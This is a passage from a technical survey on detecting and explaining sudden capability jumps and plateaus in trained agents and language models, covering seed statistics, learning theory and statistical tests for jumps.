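The bootstrap also works poorly for all-or-nothing outcomes. If five out of five runs succeed, every new sample contains only successes, and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%. A Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, runs from 57% to 100%. Even with 50 successes in 50 runs, its lower limit is 92.9%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses this kind of interval for the chance that a new seed will reach the second phase of a task.

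### Showing every run

Researchers studying sudden improvement should plot every run separately, as a curve over training or a dot at each size. They should define success before they see the results, then report the share of successful runs, with an uncertainty interval, and the average score among those runs. Agarwal and colleagues also urge researchers to publish the scores of all their runs so that others can analyse them differently.

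O'Keeffe reports these figures for a comparison between ordinary training and a curriculum that favours equation types on which the agent is improving or has had little practice:

| Training | Successful runs | Average of all runs | Average of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 of 5 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| With curriculum | 6 of 8 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

The overall average score more than doubled, but the share of successful runs rose only from 60% to 75%. That increase alone would have raised the average to only about 0.36. Most of the gain came from higher scores among the successful runs, which can't be seen from the overall average alone.

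There is little evidence that the curriculum prevents stalling, since O'Keeffe found no significant difference in the number of successes. He suggests that a proper test would need at least 20 seeds per group. That could detect a rise in the success rate from 60% to about 95%, but confirming a rise to 75% would take roughly 150 seeds per group.

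## Theory and internal measurements

Running more seeds can show how often a jump occurs, but not why. To explain a jump, researchers need a theory of how the agent learns and measurements inside the network to test that theory. In even the simplest theory of learning from reward, performance stays on a long plateau and then climbs steeply.

### A steep climb from a smooth rule

Suppose the maze agent's policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probability of reaching the goal is the logistic function

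$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}$$

Policy gradient methods, a family that includes A2C and GRPO, move the parameters in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. With a reward of 1 at the goal and no discounting, the expected return is $p$. The slope of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, so $\theta$ changes at that rate, and $p$ changes at that rate times the slope:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

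The unit of time is arbitrary and depends on the learning rate. Progress is slow near $p = 0$ for two reasons: the agent rarely has a success to learn from, and a small change in $\theta$ barely changes $p$. An agent that starts at 0.001 improves as follows:

| Time $t$ | 0 | 500 | 900 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,013 | 1,026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability $p$ | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

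The agent needs 1,000 units of time to reach 10% and only about 27 more to reach 90%. If it starts at 0.01% instead, the plateau lasts about 10,000 units and the climb still takes about 27. The climb then looks ten times as steep on a plot of the whole run, even though the agent follows the same smooth equation throughout.

The learning itself speeds up because successes become more frequent, so this climb would remain under a different score. The parameter $\theta$, a continuous measure of skill, rises from −6.9 to −4.6 in the first 900 units, then from −2.2 to 2.2 in the 27 units of the climb.

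The equation suggests a more useful quantity to plot, $1/p$, which is the average number of attempts per success. While $p$ is small, $dp/dt$ is close to $p^2$, so $1/p$ falls by about 1 per unit of time. It is 1,000 at the start and 500 at $t = 500$, and a straight line through these two points reaches zero at $t = 1{,}000$. A researcher could therefore forecast the climb while the agent was still failing 99.8% of the time. But measuring each point to within about 10% takes around 100 successes, or 100,000 episodes at the start and 50,000 at $t = 500$, and the forecast would still have a standard error of about 140 units. It also assumes that the one-parameter rule holds, which is far from guaranteed in a network with millions of parameters.

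The equation describes only the average update. If $p = 0.001$ and each update uses 100 episodes, about 90% of updates contain no successes. The length of the plateau then depends partly on when the first successes happen to occur, which is one reason seeds start improving at different times.

### Two skills in one network

A plateau can also begin after the agent has already learned something. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa et al., 2019) traced such plateaus to competition between skills. In its smallest example, the agent faces one of two situations, chooses one of two actions, and gets a reward of 1 if the action suits the situation. The network has one parameter for each situation and a shared one that favours the first action in both situations. Raising the shared parameter helps in the first situation and hurts in the second.

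Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the success probabilities in the two situations, and write $u_k$ for the product $J_k(1-J_k)$. The first probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2u_1^2 - u_1u_2$$

and the second follows the same equation with the labels swapped. The first term is the plateau equation, doubled because two parameters now contribute to each skill. The second term is the interference. The second skill gets worse whenever $u_1$ is more than twice $u_2$.

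Suppose the agent starts with a 10% chance of success in the first situation and 1% in the second. With a separate network for each, it would reach 50% in the second situation after about 54 units of time. In the shared network, its success rate in the first situation passes 90% within 15 units, but its rate in the second falls to about 0.01%. This leaves almost no successes in the second situation to learn from, and the rate there doesn't reach 50% until around 12,000 units. The agent's total return climbs, stays flat for nearly the whole run, and climbs again.

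This effect, which Schaul and colleagues call ray interference, requires both that skills conflict over shared parameters and that the agent's performance affects the data it learns from. It disappears if each skill has its own network, if the agent learns from uniformly random actions, or if the agent is told the right action in each situation. In simulations that started from low performance, a fifth of ordinary runs went through a plateau where total success grew by no more than 0.00001 per unit of time. With eight situations and eight actions, most learning curves looked like staircases, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

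The theory comes with a way to detect ray interference. If researchers know the separate sources of reward, they can check whether progress on one stalls while another improves, then train a separate network on each using the same fixed data. If they know only the total return, they can look for plateaus in single runs, since averaging over runs tends to hide them. They can then change the network to reduce the conflict, or fix the data so that it no longer depends on the agent's performance. If either change removes the plateaus, ray interference was probably responsible.

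Zheng and colleagues proposed this mechanism for the crossover between network sizes in Craftax but didn't run such controls. The equations are exact only for the toy example, and Schaul and colleagues present the extension to Atari games as a hypothesis. They also note that many deep reinforcement learning systems show no plateaus, even in complex environments.

Skills can also emerge in sequence because some are harder than others. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* analyses training on a mixture of tasks that need different numbers of steps. The model learns the short tasks first, then progresses to longer ones. If the next tasks are much longer than those already learned, the theory predicts a long plateau with almost no reward on them, then a rapid rise. The plateau's duration therefore depends on the gaps in task length as well as on the hardest task,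 so adding tasks of intermediate length should shorten it.

### Regret against complexity

In these theories, the agent stays on a plateau because learning is slow there. Elliott and colleagues instead start from the idea that a simple policy with higher regret can be preferable until the agent has seen enough data. They analyse an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all possible settings of the network's parameters. After $n$ episodes, it weights each setting by roughly $e^{-nG}$, where $G$ is that setting's regret. A policy gets more weight when its regret is low, and also when many parameter settings produce nearly the same result.

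The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how scarce the parameter settings near a policy are that perform almost as well as it does. The volume of nearby settings whose regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the local minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. For a network with one parameter $w$, the coefficient is $1/2$ if regret rises as $w^2$, and $1/4$ if it rises as $w^4$, which is flatter near zero. A policy with a low coefficient is simple in the sense that the network's parameters can be set imprecisely and it will still work almost as well.

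For large $n$, the learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

$$nG + \lambda \ln n$$

The regret term grows faster than the complexity term, so more data eventually favours the better policy. Suppose a complex policy has regret lower by $\delta G$ and a coefficient higher by $\delta\lambda$. The preference switches at a critical sample size $n^*$, which satisfies

$$\frac{n^*}{\ln n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

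For example, if $\delta\lambda = 98$ and $\delta G = 0.01$, the right-hand side is 9,800 and $n^*$ is about 114,000 episodes. If the gap in regret were twice as large, the switch would come at about 53,000 episodes. Steady accumulation of data can produce an abrupt change of policy. At $n^*$ the two policies are equally favoured, but with 1% more data the odds are about 30,000 to 1 for the better one, ignoring smaller terms in the formula.

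The theorem requires that no episode's return can exceed the best expected return from its starting position, which rules out most games of chance. For policies that are only locally optimal, as policies on a plateau usually are, it also requires a further condition that has to be checked case by case.

### Stages of the cheese agent

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on the agent that searches for cheese. Its grid has 11 by 11 open squares, which allow 14,520 combinations of agent and cheese positions, few enough to calculate the regret exactly. Any step in the curve therefore could not come from luck in the test episodes. The agent used a network with 15 convolutional layers and learned by REINFORCE, the most basic policy gradient method.

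The team defined the stages as sets of policies. In phase 1, the agent moves up or left with equal probability. In phase 2b, it goes to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese where possible, and in phase 3 it goes directly to the cheese. They also defined a phase 2a, in which the agent heads for the corner and ignores the cheese. A policy is a list of four probabilities for each of the 14,520 positions, so the team could measure the distance between a checkpoint's policy and the nearest policy in each set. They assigned the checkpoint to a phase if this distance was less than 15% of the maximum. Moderately different cutoffs barely changed the timing of the phases.

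This rule is much better than judging the stages by eye, but it can only detect stages that the researchers have already described, so it would miss an unexpected strategy like surfing in hide-and-seek.

The team trained 14 or 15 seeds at each of twelve settings, which combined random cheese placement in 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% of episodes with a discount of 0.97, 0.98 or 0.99. Agents entered phase 1 early at every setting, but they didn't always pass through phase 2b. With a discount of 0.99 and random placement in 60% or 70% of episodes, every run went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. Some runs also did this with a discount of 0.98 and random placement in 70% of episodes.

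The formula offers an explanation for these skipped stages. The learner should skip phase 2b if regret falls enough from phase 2b to 3 compared with the fall from 1 to 2b. The team estimates the complexity of phases 1, 2b and 3 at 28, 126 and 329, so the two increases are 98 and 203. Phase 2b would therefore never be the preferred policy if the second fall in regret were more than about twice the first. Random placement makes the second fall larger, because an agent in phase 2b misses much of the randomly placed cheese. A discount near 1 reduces the penalty for phase 1's detours, which makes the first fall smaller. Both effects are in the observed direction, though the complexity estimates come from a single setting.

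The timing is harder to reconcile with the theory. The number of policy updates before the move from phase 1 to phase 2b closely followed

$$-180 + 688\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of episodes with random placement and $\gamma$ is the discount. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula gives 919 updates for a discount of 0.98 and 1,674 for 0.99. Its error was never more than about 9%, so the timing was very predictable. But the team chose the coefficients to fit these same runs, and did not derive them from the theory. More random placement also delayed the move, although Elliott and colleagues argue that it should give agents more reason to leave phase 1.

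### Measuring complexity during training

To estimate the local learning coefficient, the team randomly perturbed a trained network's parameters while pulling them back towards their original values and towards low regret. They then measured the average rise in regret, which is multiplied by 1,000 under their settings to give the estimate. They used 25 models trained with random placement in 60% of episodes and a discount of 0.98. They chose this setting because most runs showed two transitions.

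| Phase | Average estimate | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | 329 | 85 |

Complexity rose as regret fell, as the theory predicts. Part of the rise could be an artefact of the method, since a policy with a higher return can lose more of it when its parameters are disturbed. This can't be the whole explanation, because the complexity estimate gradually fell again during phase 3 even though the policy and its regret barely changed. The network was evidently developing a simpler way to produce the same behaviour.

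The main weakness is the gap between the Bayesian learner and actual training. The learner compares all parameter settings at once and can shift its preference to a distant one, whereas a real network has one setting at a time and changes it in small steps. Elliott and colleagues match $n$ to the number of episodes seen so far, but they have no theorem connecting the two processes and call the connection an open problem.

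Other theories also predict stages of increasing complexity. Barez and colleagues describe work in which gradient descent learns increasingly complex solutions as it slows down near a series of saddle points, where the slope is zero but a downhill direction still exists. Rising complexity and falling regret alone therefore don't show that the Bayesian trade-off causes the stages. A stronger test would use the exact regret and estimated complexity of each phase to predict, for new settings, when the agent will leave each phase and which phases it will skip.

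### A predicted threshold for collapse

A 2026 theory of language-model training predicts where a threshold should lie for models that reward themselves. Such a model answers each problem several times, treats its most common answer as correct, and reinforces the attempts that match it. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters this way on sets of 32 to 16,384 mathematics problems. With 32 or 128 problems, training stayed stable for all 600 updates. With 512 or more, the model's answers to each problem became more consistent while its accuracy fell. Three seeds at each of the sizes 32, 128 and 512 gave the same pattern.

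Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this as a race. In the simplest version, there are $N$ problems with two possible answers, + and −. Each problem has its own parameter, and all of them depend with strength $c$ on a shared parameter that pushes every answer the same way. If the model gives + with probability $p$ and takes three votes, training pushes the problem towards its current majority answer with an average force of

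$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This force gets stronger with confidence until the preferred answer has a probability of about 79%, and then weakens. Suppose half of the problems lean towards + and half towards −, so that their effects on the shared parameter cancel. If chance then tilts the shared parameter slightly towards +, the problems that lean towards + become more confident and exert more force, while the others become less confident and exert less, so the tilt grows. It stops growing once the answers to most problems have settled. With more problems, each gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to settle, so the tilt has more time to grow.

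The resulting critical number of problems is

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{c^2 \ln(F_{\max}/F_0)}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial tilt, $F_0$ is the initial force and $F_{\max}$ is its maximum. In simulations, the numerator behaved like a constant of about 2.6. With $c = 0.1$ and an initial confidence of 62%, $F_0$ is 0.058 and $F_{\max}$ is 0.096, so the formula gives a threshold of about 510 problems. The simulations put it at 536. Doubling $c$ should cut the threshold to roughly a quarter.

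The simulations largely agreed with the theory. Changing $c$ moved the threshold from 60 to 5,750 problems, roughly in proportion to $c^{-2.2}$. The theory predicts an exponent of −2 with a small correction. A 16-fold change in batch size moved the threshold by a factor of only 2.2. Populations that started above 79% confidence never collapsed.

Ding then trained a small transformer to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In an ordinary version, collapse became more common as the number of problems grew. In another version, Ding ran the network on each input and on a copy with the two halves swapped, then subtracted one output from the other. The subtraction cancels any push that is the same for all inputs, and this network never collapsed. When Ding added a shared push back in, collapse returned and became more common as the push got stronger.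 This is good evidence that the shared direction causes the collapse.

The theory was much worse at forecasting which networks would collapse. Measurements taken after brief training with correct labels, but before self-rewarded training, predicted the majority outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. They ranked the networks fairly well by risk of collapse but greatly underestimated that risk. At one setting, the initial measurements implied that the tilt would grow almost not at all, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. One reason is that the theory assumes the coupling between problems has a fixed strength, when it actually changes during training. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, so the theory offers only a possible, after-the-fact explanation for the threshold that He and colleagues found between 128 and 512 problems.

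### Choosing an order parameter

To decide whether a run had collapsed, Ding used an order parameter, the kind of quantity that physicists use to track a phase transition. If $s_i$ is +1 or −1 according to the answer that the model prefers on problem $i$, the order parameter is

$$\Phi = \left|\frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N}{N}\right|$$

The order parameter is 0 when the answers are evenly balanced and 1 when they are all the same. If 70 of 100 answers are +, it is 0.4. Ding counted a run as collapsed when it was above 0.5, meaning more than three quarters of the answers agreed. Calculating it doesn't require an answer key, so it can reveal the change even when nobody can measure accuracy.

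Monitoring only $\Phi$ can also miss a failure. Ding tried to prevent collapse by rewarding the transformer for keeping its answers balanced overall. The answers stayed balanced, so $\Phi$ remained low, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network had settled on another pattern unrelated to the task.

For the cheese agent, one could measure the share of positions in which moving the cheese changes the agent's most probable action. This share would be near zero when the agent heads for the corner and large when it seeks the cheese. Unlike the return, it would not rise just because the agent found a quicker way to the corner. It would also directly measure a qualitative change in behavior, without requiring a list of expected phases.

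Finding an order parameter for a jump is not enough to show that it is a phase transition in the strict sense, which also requires the transition to sharpen as the system grows. In Ding's simulations, the probability of collapse rose from 0 to 1 over a three- to fourfold increase in the number of problems. Curves with thresholds from 60 to 8,740 problems largely coincided once Ding rescaled them, which suggests that the transition's relative width stayed about the same in larger systems. The threshold is real in these simulations, but they don't show the required sharpening.

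### When internal and behavioural changes differ

A network can change gradually inside while its behaviour changes abruptly. Suppose that at each of the 15 steps to the goal, the maze agent chooses between an old habit with a fixed strength of 5 and a new, correct rule whose strength $s$ grows steadily from 0 to 10. It follows the new rule with probability $e^s/(e^s + e^5)$:

| Strength of the new rule | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
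|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right move | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Chance of 15 right moves | 0.003% | 1% | 15% | 48% | 76% | 90% |

The new rule is already at half its final strength while the agent still almost never reaches the goal. A researcher who could measure $s$ would see steady progress throughout the plateau.

The best-studied real case is the grokking of modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Small networks memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers worked out the trigonometric method that the finished network used, then measured traces of it at earlier checkpoints. The method had developed gradually while accuracy on new examples stayed flat. Accuracy jumped when the method was complete and the network lost its memorised answers.

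A progress measure is a number calculated from a network's internals that changes continuously as a mechanism forms. The survey gives similar examples from language models, including fact-recall circuits that form during a plateau, before performance improves. A sharp change in one part of a network's behaviour need not come from a sharp change in any component. In some controlled experiments, many attention heads slowly learned to copy earlier patterns, and their combined effect produced the jump.

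A network can also change internally while its behaviour stays almost the same. The cheese agent's complexity fell in this way during phase 3, and different components can take over an algorithm without any visible change in what the network does. An internal transition is therefore not by itself evidence of a new ability. The order of events does not prove causation either. AlphaZero acquired chess concepts before its openings changed, but the concepts may not have caused that change.

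Progress measures could in principle warn of a jump, but almost all the evidence is retrospective. Researchers usually study the finished network, decide what to measure, and then go back through the saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues point out that the same is true of the local learning coefficient, which nobody has yet used to predict a transition. In a fair test, researchers would derive the measure from one run, fix the warning level, and then apply it to runs with new seeds while they are still training. They would also have to count false alarms, including runs in which the internal measure rises but the ability never appears.

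### What a mechanism adds

A mechanism strengthens a claim of emergence if it predicts what will happen when researchers change the conditions. If disabling a component in the finished network removes the ability, the network depends on that component, but the component's formation may not have caused the jump.

Barez and colleagues review an experiment on induction heads that comes closer to establishing a cause. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. They form in a short period of training, when the model also becomes much better at using its context. The mechanism normally needs two layers, so the researchers altered the architecture to let it form in one. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier. Ding's transformer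 experiment provides similarly strong evidence, because removing the proposed cause prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back.

Still, a correct mechanism does not establish every part of a claim of emergence, and it can even count against some parts. If a researcher can use the plateau equation to forecast a climb, the climb is steep but no longer unpredictable. The equation also does not show a change in kind, since its agent has one parameter and only becomes more likely to succeed. The climb is not a discontinuity, because the equation is smooth.

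Scarce rewards, competition between skills and a trade-off between regret and complexity can also all produce a plateau followed by a steep improvement. Letting the agent learn from successful episodes recorded by another policy could help separate these explanations. If scarce successes cause the plateau, it should become much shorter. In the theory of Elliott and colleagues, the critical number of episodes depends mainly on the regret and complexity of the competing policies, regardless of which policy collected the data. A plateau that nearly vanished would therefore favour the explanation based on scarce successes, while one of unchanged length would count against it.

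## Statistical tests for a jump

Researchers found most of the jumps described so far by looking at a plot. A statistical test replaces this judgement with a rule that anyone can apply to the same numbers. The main tests, roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest, are:

| Test | What it detects | Sense of "jump" |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughness and linearity | One step much larger than the typical step | Steep |
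| Onset rule | When a score passes a threshold and stays there | None (it only dates a change) |
| Change-point fit | A break that fits the data better than a smooth curve | Steep |
| Broken power law | Where a trend bends, and how sharply | Steep |
| Extrapolation | A result outside the range forecast from smaller scales | Unpredicted |
| Sharpening | A transition that narrows as the system grows | Discontinuous |

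None of these tests can show from the return alone that a change is qualitative. To show that, researchers would have to apply the tests to a measure of behaviour, such as how often moving the cheese changes the agent's next move.

### Breakthroughness and linearity

BIG-Bench came with two summary numbers for a scaling curve, whose formulas Zhao and colleagues restate. Let $y_1, y_2, \dots$ be the scores in order of increasing scale. Let $I$ be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest comes first. Breakthroughness $B$ and linearity $L$ are

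$$B = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{median of } (y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}} \qquad L = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{mean of } (y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

A single huge step barely affects the median but dominates the mean, so a jump produces high breakthroughness and low linearity. Two invented series show the contrast:

| Scores at six network sizes | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.80, 0.82 | 40 | 2.4 |
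| 0.02, 0.18, 0.34, 0.50, 0.66, 0.82 | 5 | 5 |

Both series rise by 0.80. In the first, the median step is 0.02, so the ratio of the rise to the median step is 40. The root mean square step is 0.33, and dividing the rise by it gives a linearity of 2.4. In the second, every step is 0.16, so both ratios are 5.

Neither formula uses the network sizes themselves, so a step between networks that differ in size by a factor of 100 counts the same as a step between networks of similar size. The result therefore depends heavily on which sizes the researcher tests. If four more networks fill the gap in the first series and score 0.21, 0.36, 0.50 and 0.65, breakthroughness falls from 40 to 5.7 and linearity rises to 7.2, although the original six networks are the same. If the four extra networks are small instead, and the score rises from 0.02 to 0.06 in seven equal steps, breakthroughness rises from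 40 to 140.

Running more test episodes can also raise breakthroughness. On a plateau, the typical step is only test noise, so running 100 times as many episodes makes it ten times smaller and breakthroughness about ten times larger. A single lucky result can also produce a high score. For example, the series 0.02, 0.03, 0.80, 0.04, 0.05, 0.03 scores 39. I know of no agent study that reports either number. They are most useful for choosing which few of several hundred curves to examine more closely.

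A significance test at least separates a steep change from noise. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, ran one on language agents that had to keep track of 5, 10, 20 or 40 rooms, containers and objects. They tested whether success fell by more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings:

$$T = \frac{\Delta - 0.30}{\text{SE}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the observed drop in the success rate. SE is its standard error, calculated from the two success rates that would fit the data best if the true drop were exactly 30 points. With 100 attempts per setting and a 1% significance level, an observed drop centred on a 50% success rate has to be at least about 46 points to pass. The four-by-four grid of settings had 24 pairs of neighbours, and so 24 chances of a false alarm. The main results remained significant under both the Bonferroni correction, which divides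 the significance level by the number of tests, and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results.

The test still depends on the grid spacing, since any continuous decline would fail it if the settings were close enough together. Selection is also a concern, because Song and Cai ran their confirmatory experiments in the only environment that had passed a pilot test, which required both models to show a drop of at least 20 points between neighbouring settings. The agents were already trained, and the experiment varied task difficulty rather than the agents' training or size. Song and Cai use "phase transition" only for the pattern on their grid and make no claim about larger systems.

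### Dating the onset

Researchers need a rule for deciding when an ability appeared. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) mentions two from earlier work, which place the onset at the steepest slope or at the first crossing of a threshold. The paper itself fits three connected straight lines to the curve and takes the first joint as the onset. The invented maze curve rises from 3% at 4 million steps to 84% at 5 million. Its steepest slope lies between these two checkpoints, a 50% threshold puts the onset at 5 million, and the first joint would be close to 4 million. If the climb were more gradual, the three dates could be much further apart.

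A single threshold crossing can easily be luck. If an agent's true success rate stays at 40% and it is tested on ten fresh episodes at each of 100 checkpoints, it will almost certainly score at least 70% once, but the chance that it does so at three checkpoints in a row is only about 1.5%. But if the agent is tested on the same ten mazes every time, a lucky score may carry over from one checkpoint to the next, so requiring several crossings in a row gives much less protection against false alarms.

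*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) trained simple networks to place objects and relations in an abstract space, then tested them on combinations of relations that they had not seen in training. It counted an ability as present from the first evaluation at which accuracy reached 100% and a continuous error fell below 0.5, provided that both held for ten consecutive evaluations. Such a strict rule works well when the tests contain little noise, but with noisy tests it can date the onset far too late. For example, if the threshold is 70%, an agent with a true success rate of 75% that is tested on ten episodes per checkpoint has only an 8% chance of reaching the threshold at ten checkpoints in a row.

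An onset date does not show that the change was steep or surprising. Rydel's theory predicted when 16 abilities would appear in each of 200 artificial worlds, using smooth equations and each network's initial weights. At every network depth, at least 98.8% of the predicted dates were within one evaluation interval of the observed dates.

For agents, a related rule detects plateaus. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) takes the total rewards of the last 600 attempts at a task and calculates $\rho$, the rank correlation between reward and time. It then scores the flatness of the curve as

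$$\frac{1}{1 + 1000\rho^2}$$

The score is 1 if $\rho = 0$ and 0.09 if $\rho = 0.1$. With 600 independent attempts and no trend, chance typically produces a $\rho$ of about 0.04, which gives a score near 0.4. The rule can also classify slow progress as a climb, because a rank correlation does not depend on how large the improvements are, so a steady rise from 2% to 3% can score the same as one from 2% to 90%.

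### Change points and smooth alternatives

A change-point fit looks for the place where splitting a series into two or more segments improves the fit most. Because extra segments always improve the fit, the comparison needs a penalty for each added parameter. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) uses the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\left(\frac{\text{SSE}}{n}\right) + k \ln n$$

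where $n$ is the number of measurements, SSE the sum of squared errors and $k$ the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better. The paper tries between one and six straight segments and counts the locations of the breaks among the parameters. Leaving them out would make breaks look too cheap.

The eight checkpoints of the invented maze curve, with success rates written as fractions, give:

| Curve | Parameters | Squared error | BIC |
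|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.374 | −20 |
| One sudden step | 3 | 0.0047 | −53 |
| Logistic (S-shaped) | 4 | 0.0003 | −73 |

The smooth logistic curve's lead of 20 over the sudden step is weaker evidence than it looks, although a gap that large would normally be overwhelming. Most of the lead comes from following the rise from 84% to 93% after the jump, which could easily be noise with 100 test episodes per checkpoint. The formula also assumes that all the measurements are equally noisy, but success rates near 2% vary much less than those near 85%. With a likelihood designed for counts of successes, the logistic leads by only about 3. With AICc, which penalises parameters more heavily in small samples, the step leads by just over 4.

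*The Ignition Index* (2026), which studies how information builds up across the layers of language models, accepts a step only if its AICc is at least 4 lower than the S-curve's. Otherwise it treats the data as consistent with both. The rule is sensible, but the maze curve would narrowly pass it, even though no checkpoint falls between 3% and 84% to show how the agent got from one to the other. More checkpoints during the climb would be far more informative than a better criterion.

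The choice of smooth rival matters at least as much as the penalty. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, derives the usual candidates from one model, in which a learner meets situations at random and gradually masters them. If $K$ situations are equally common and the learner masters each at first sight, the share it can handle after $t$ trials is approximately

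$$1 - e^{-t/K}$$

This exponential curve rises fastest at the start, as does a power-law curve, which results when some situations are much rarer than others. A model with a break will therefore fit almost any plateau followed by a climb better than either curve, so outperforming only these two is very weak evidence of a jump. A logistic curve is a fairer comparison. Novikov shows that one can arise if mastery becomes easier as the learner improves, or if pass/fail scoring distorts an exponential. It isn't possible to tell from the shape alone which of these happened.

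Even a logistic curve may be the wrong smooth model to compare with a change-point model when an agent's reward is sparse. In the plateau equation from the theory of policy gradients, the success rate takes about 100 units of time to rise from 1% to 10%, then another 27 to reach 90%. A logistic curve that also takes 27 units to rise from 10% to 90% would take only about 15 to rise from 1% to 10%. With enough test episodes, a change-point model could therefore fit the data better than a logistic curve even though the agent follows a smooth equation. Researchers should include the plateau equation among the smooth models they test.

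Smooth curves can also be hard to tell apart. *EdgeBench* (2026) compares how well four S-shaped curves fit the average progress of language agents that work on tasks for 12 to 72 hours. The curves' typical errors ranged from 0.390 to 0.404 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.717 for a straight line in the logarithm of time. This is good evidence for an S-shape but not for any particular formula. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* notes that reinforcement learning runs with limited compute usually don't reach the upper plateau, so researchers often lack the data to distinguish an S-curve from a line.

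Some fits also fail altogether. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) excluded about 15% of the learning curves because the software could not fit an S-curve to them. If the excluded curves come mostly from runs that never improved or improved in several stages, the remaining curves will make learning look more uniform than it was.

Searching a series for the best break raises the risk of a false alarm. In a series of 100 independent measurements with no real change, a test for a break at one location chosen in advance has a 5% chance of a false alarm at the usual cutoff of 1.96 standard errors. If the researcher tries every location in the middle 70% of the series and reports the largest jump relative to its standard error, the chance rises to about one in three. Raising the cutoff to about 3 standard errors brings the chance back to 5%.

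Correlation between checkpoints makes this worse. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of what they have learned, so a temporary dip or surge lasts for several measurements and can look like a new level. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.8 and fades at that rate, the true standard error of a long average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+0.8}{1-0.8}} = 3$$

times what the usual formula gives. Even a test at one location chosen in advance would then raise a false alarm about half the time. Researchers can correct for both problems by simulating many smooth curves with the same correlated noise, running the whole search on each, and setting the cutoff from the results. Another safeguard is to find the break in some seeds and test for it in others.

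Researchers mostly use change-point methods on agents for purposes other than detecting capability jumps. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that monitor rewards or observations to detect changes in the environment or another agent's policy, which can make old experience misleading. An agent's own improvement could trigger the same alarm.

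### Broken power laws

A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several such lines with smooth bends. With one bend, the formula is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

where $x$ is the scale, $y$ the score, $a$ the limit at very large scale and $b$ a constant. The slope on the logarithmic plot, measured after subtracting $a$, changes by $c_1$ around the scale $d$. The parameter $f$ controls how sharply it changes, with smaller values giving a sharper bend.

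The slope goes from 10% to 90% of the way to its new value while $x$ grows by a factor of $81^f$. The bend spreads over an 81-fold increase in scale if $f = 1$, but only a 1.55-fold increase if $f = 0.1$. This makes $f$ a useful measure of steepness, and unlike breakthroughness it accounts for the distance between scales. But the curve is smooth for any $f$ above zero, so a fit can't establish a discontinuity.

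Caballero and colleagues fitted the formula to published results for AlphaZero playing Connect Four, with compute, data or parameters on the horizontal axis, and for agents playing the Procgen games StarPilot and Heist. In each case they held back the results at the largest scales, and the fitted curve predicted them well. However, they show only plots for agents, and compare the broken power law with rival formulas only for vision and language, where it extrapolated best on 69% of vision tasks and 75% of language tasks.

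A bend in the fit is not by itself evidence of emergence. Each bend adds three parameters, and a curve with enough bends can fit any smooth function, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest holding out the largest scales available for fitting and choosing the number of bends that best predicts them. They also count any curve with at least one bend as having "emergent" or "phase transition" behaviour, which includes every plot in their paper and could include an agent whose progress gradually slows.

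Their most important result for forecasting comes from small transformers that learned four-digit addition. As the training set grew, performance began to improve much faster at around 415 examples. To extrapolate the curve accurately, the researchers needed results from training sets of at least 720 examples, well past the bend. They then simulated the fitted curve without noise, as if they had unlimited seeds, and still needed data up to about 415 examples.

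Under the formula, a very sharp bend can't be detected from earlier scores. With $c_1 = 1$ and a broad bend of $f = 0.5$, the score at half the critical scale is already 11% below the original trend. With $f = 0.05$, it is below the trend by only one part in 20 million, which is too little to detect with any realistic number of test episodes.

### Forecasting the next scale

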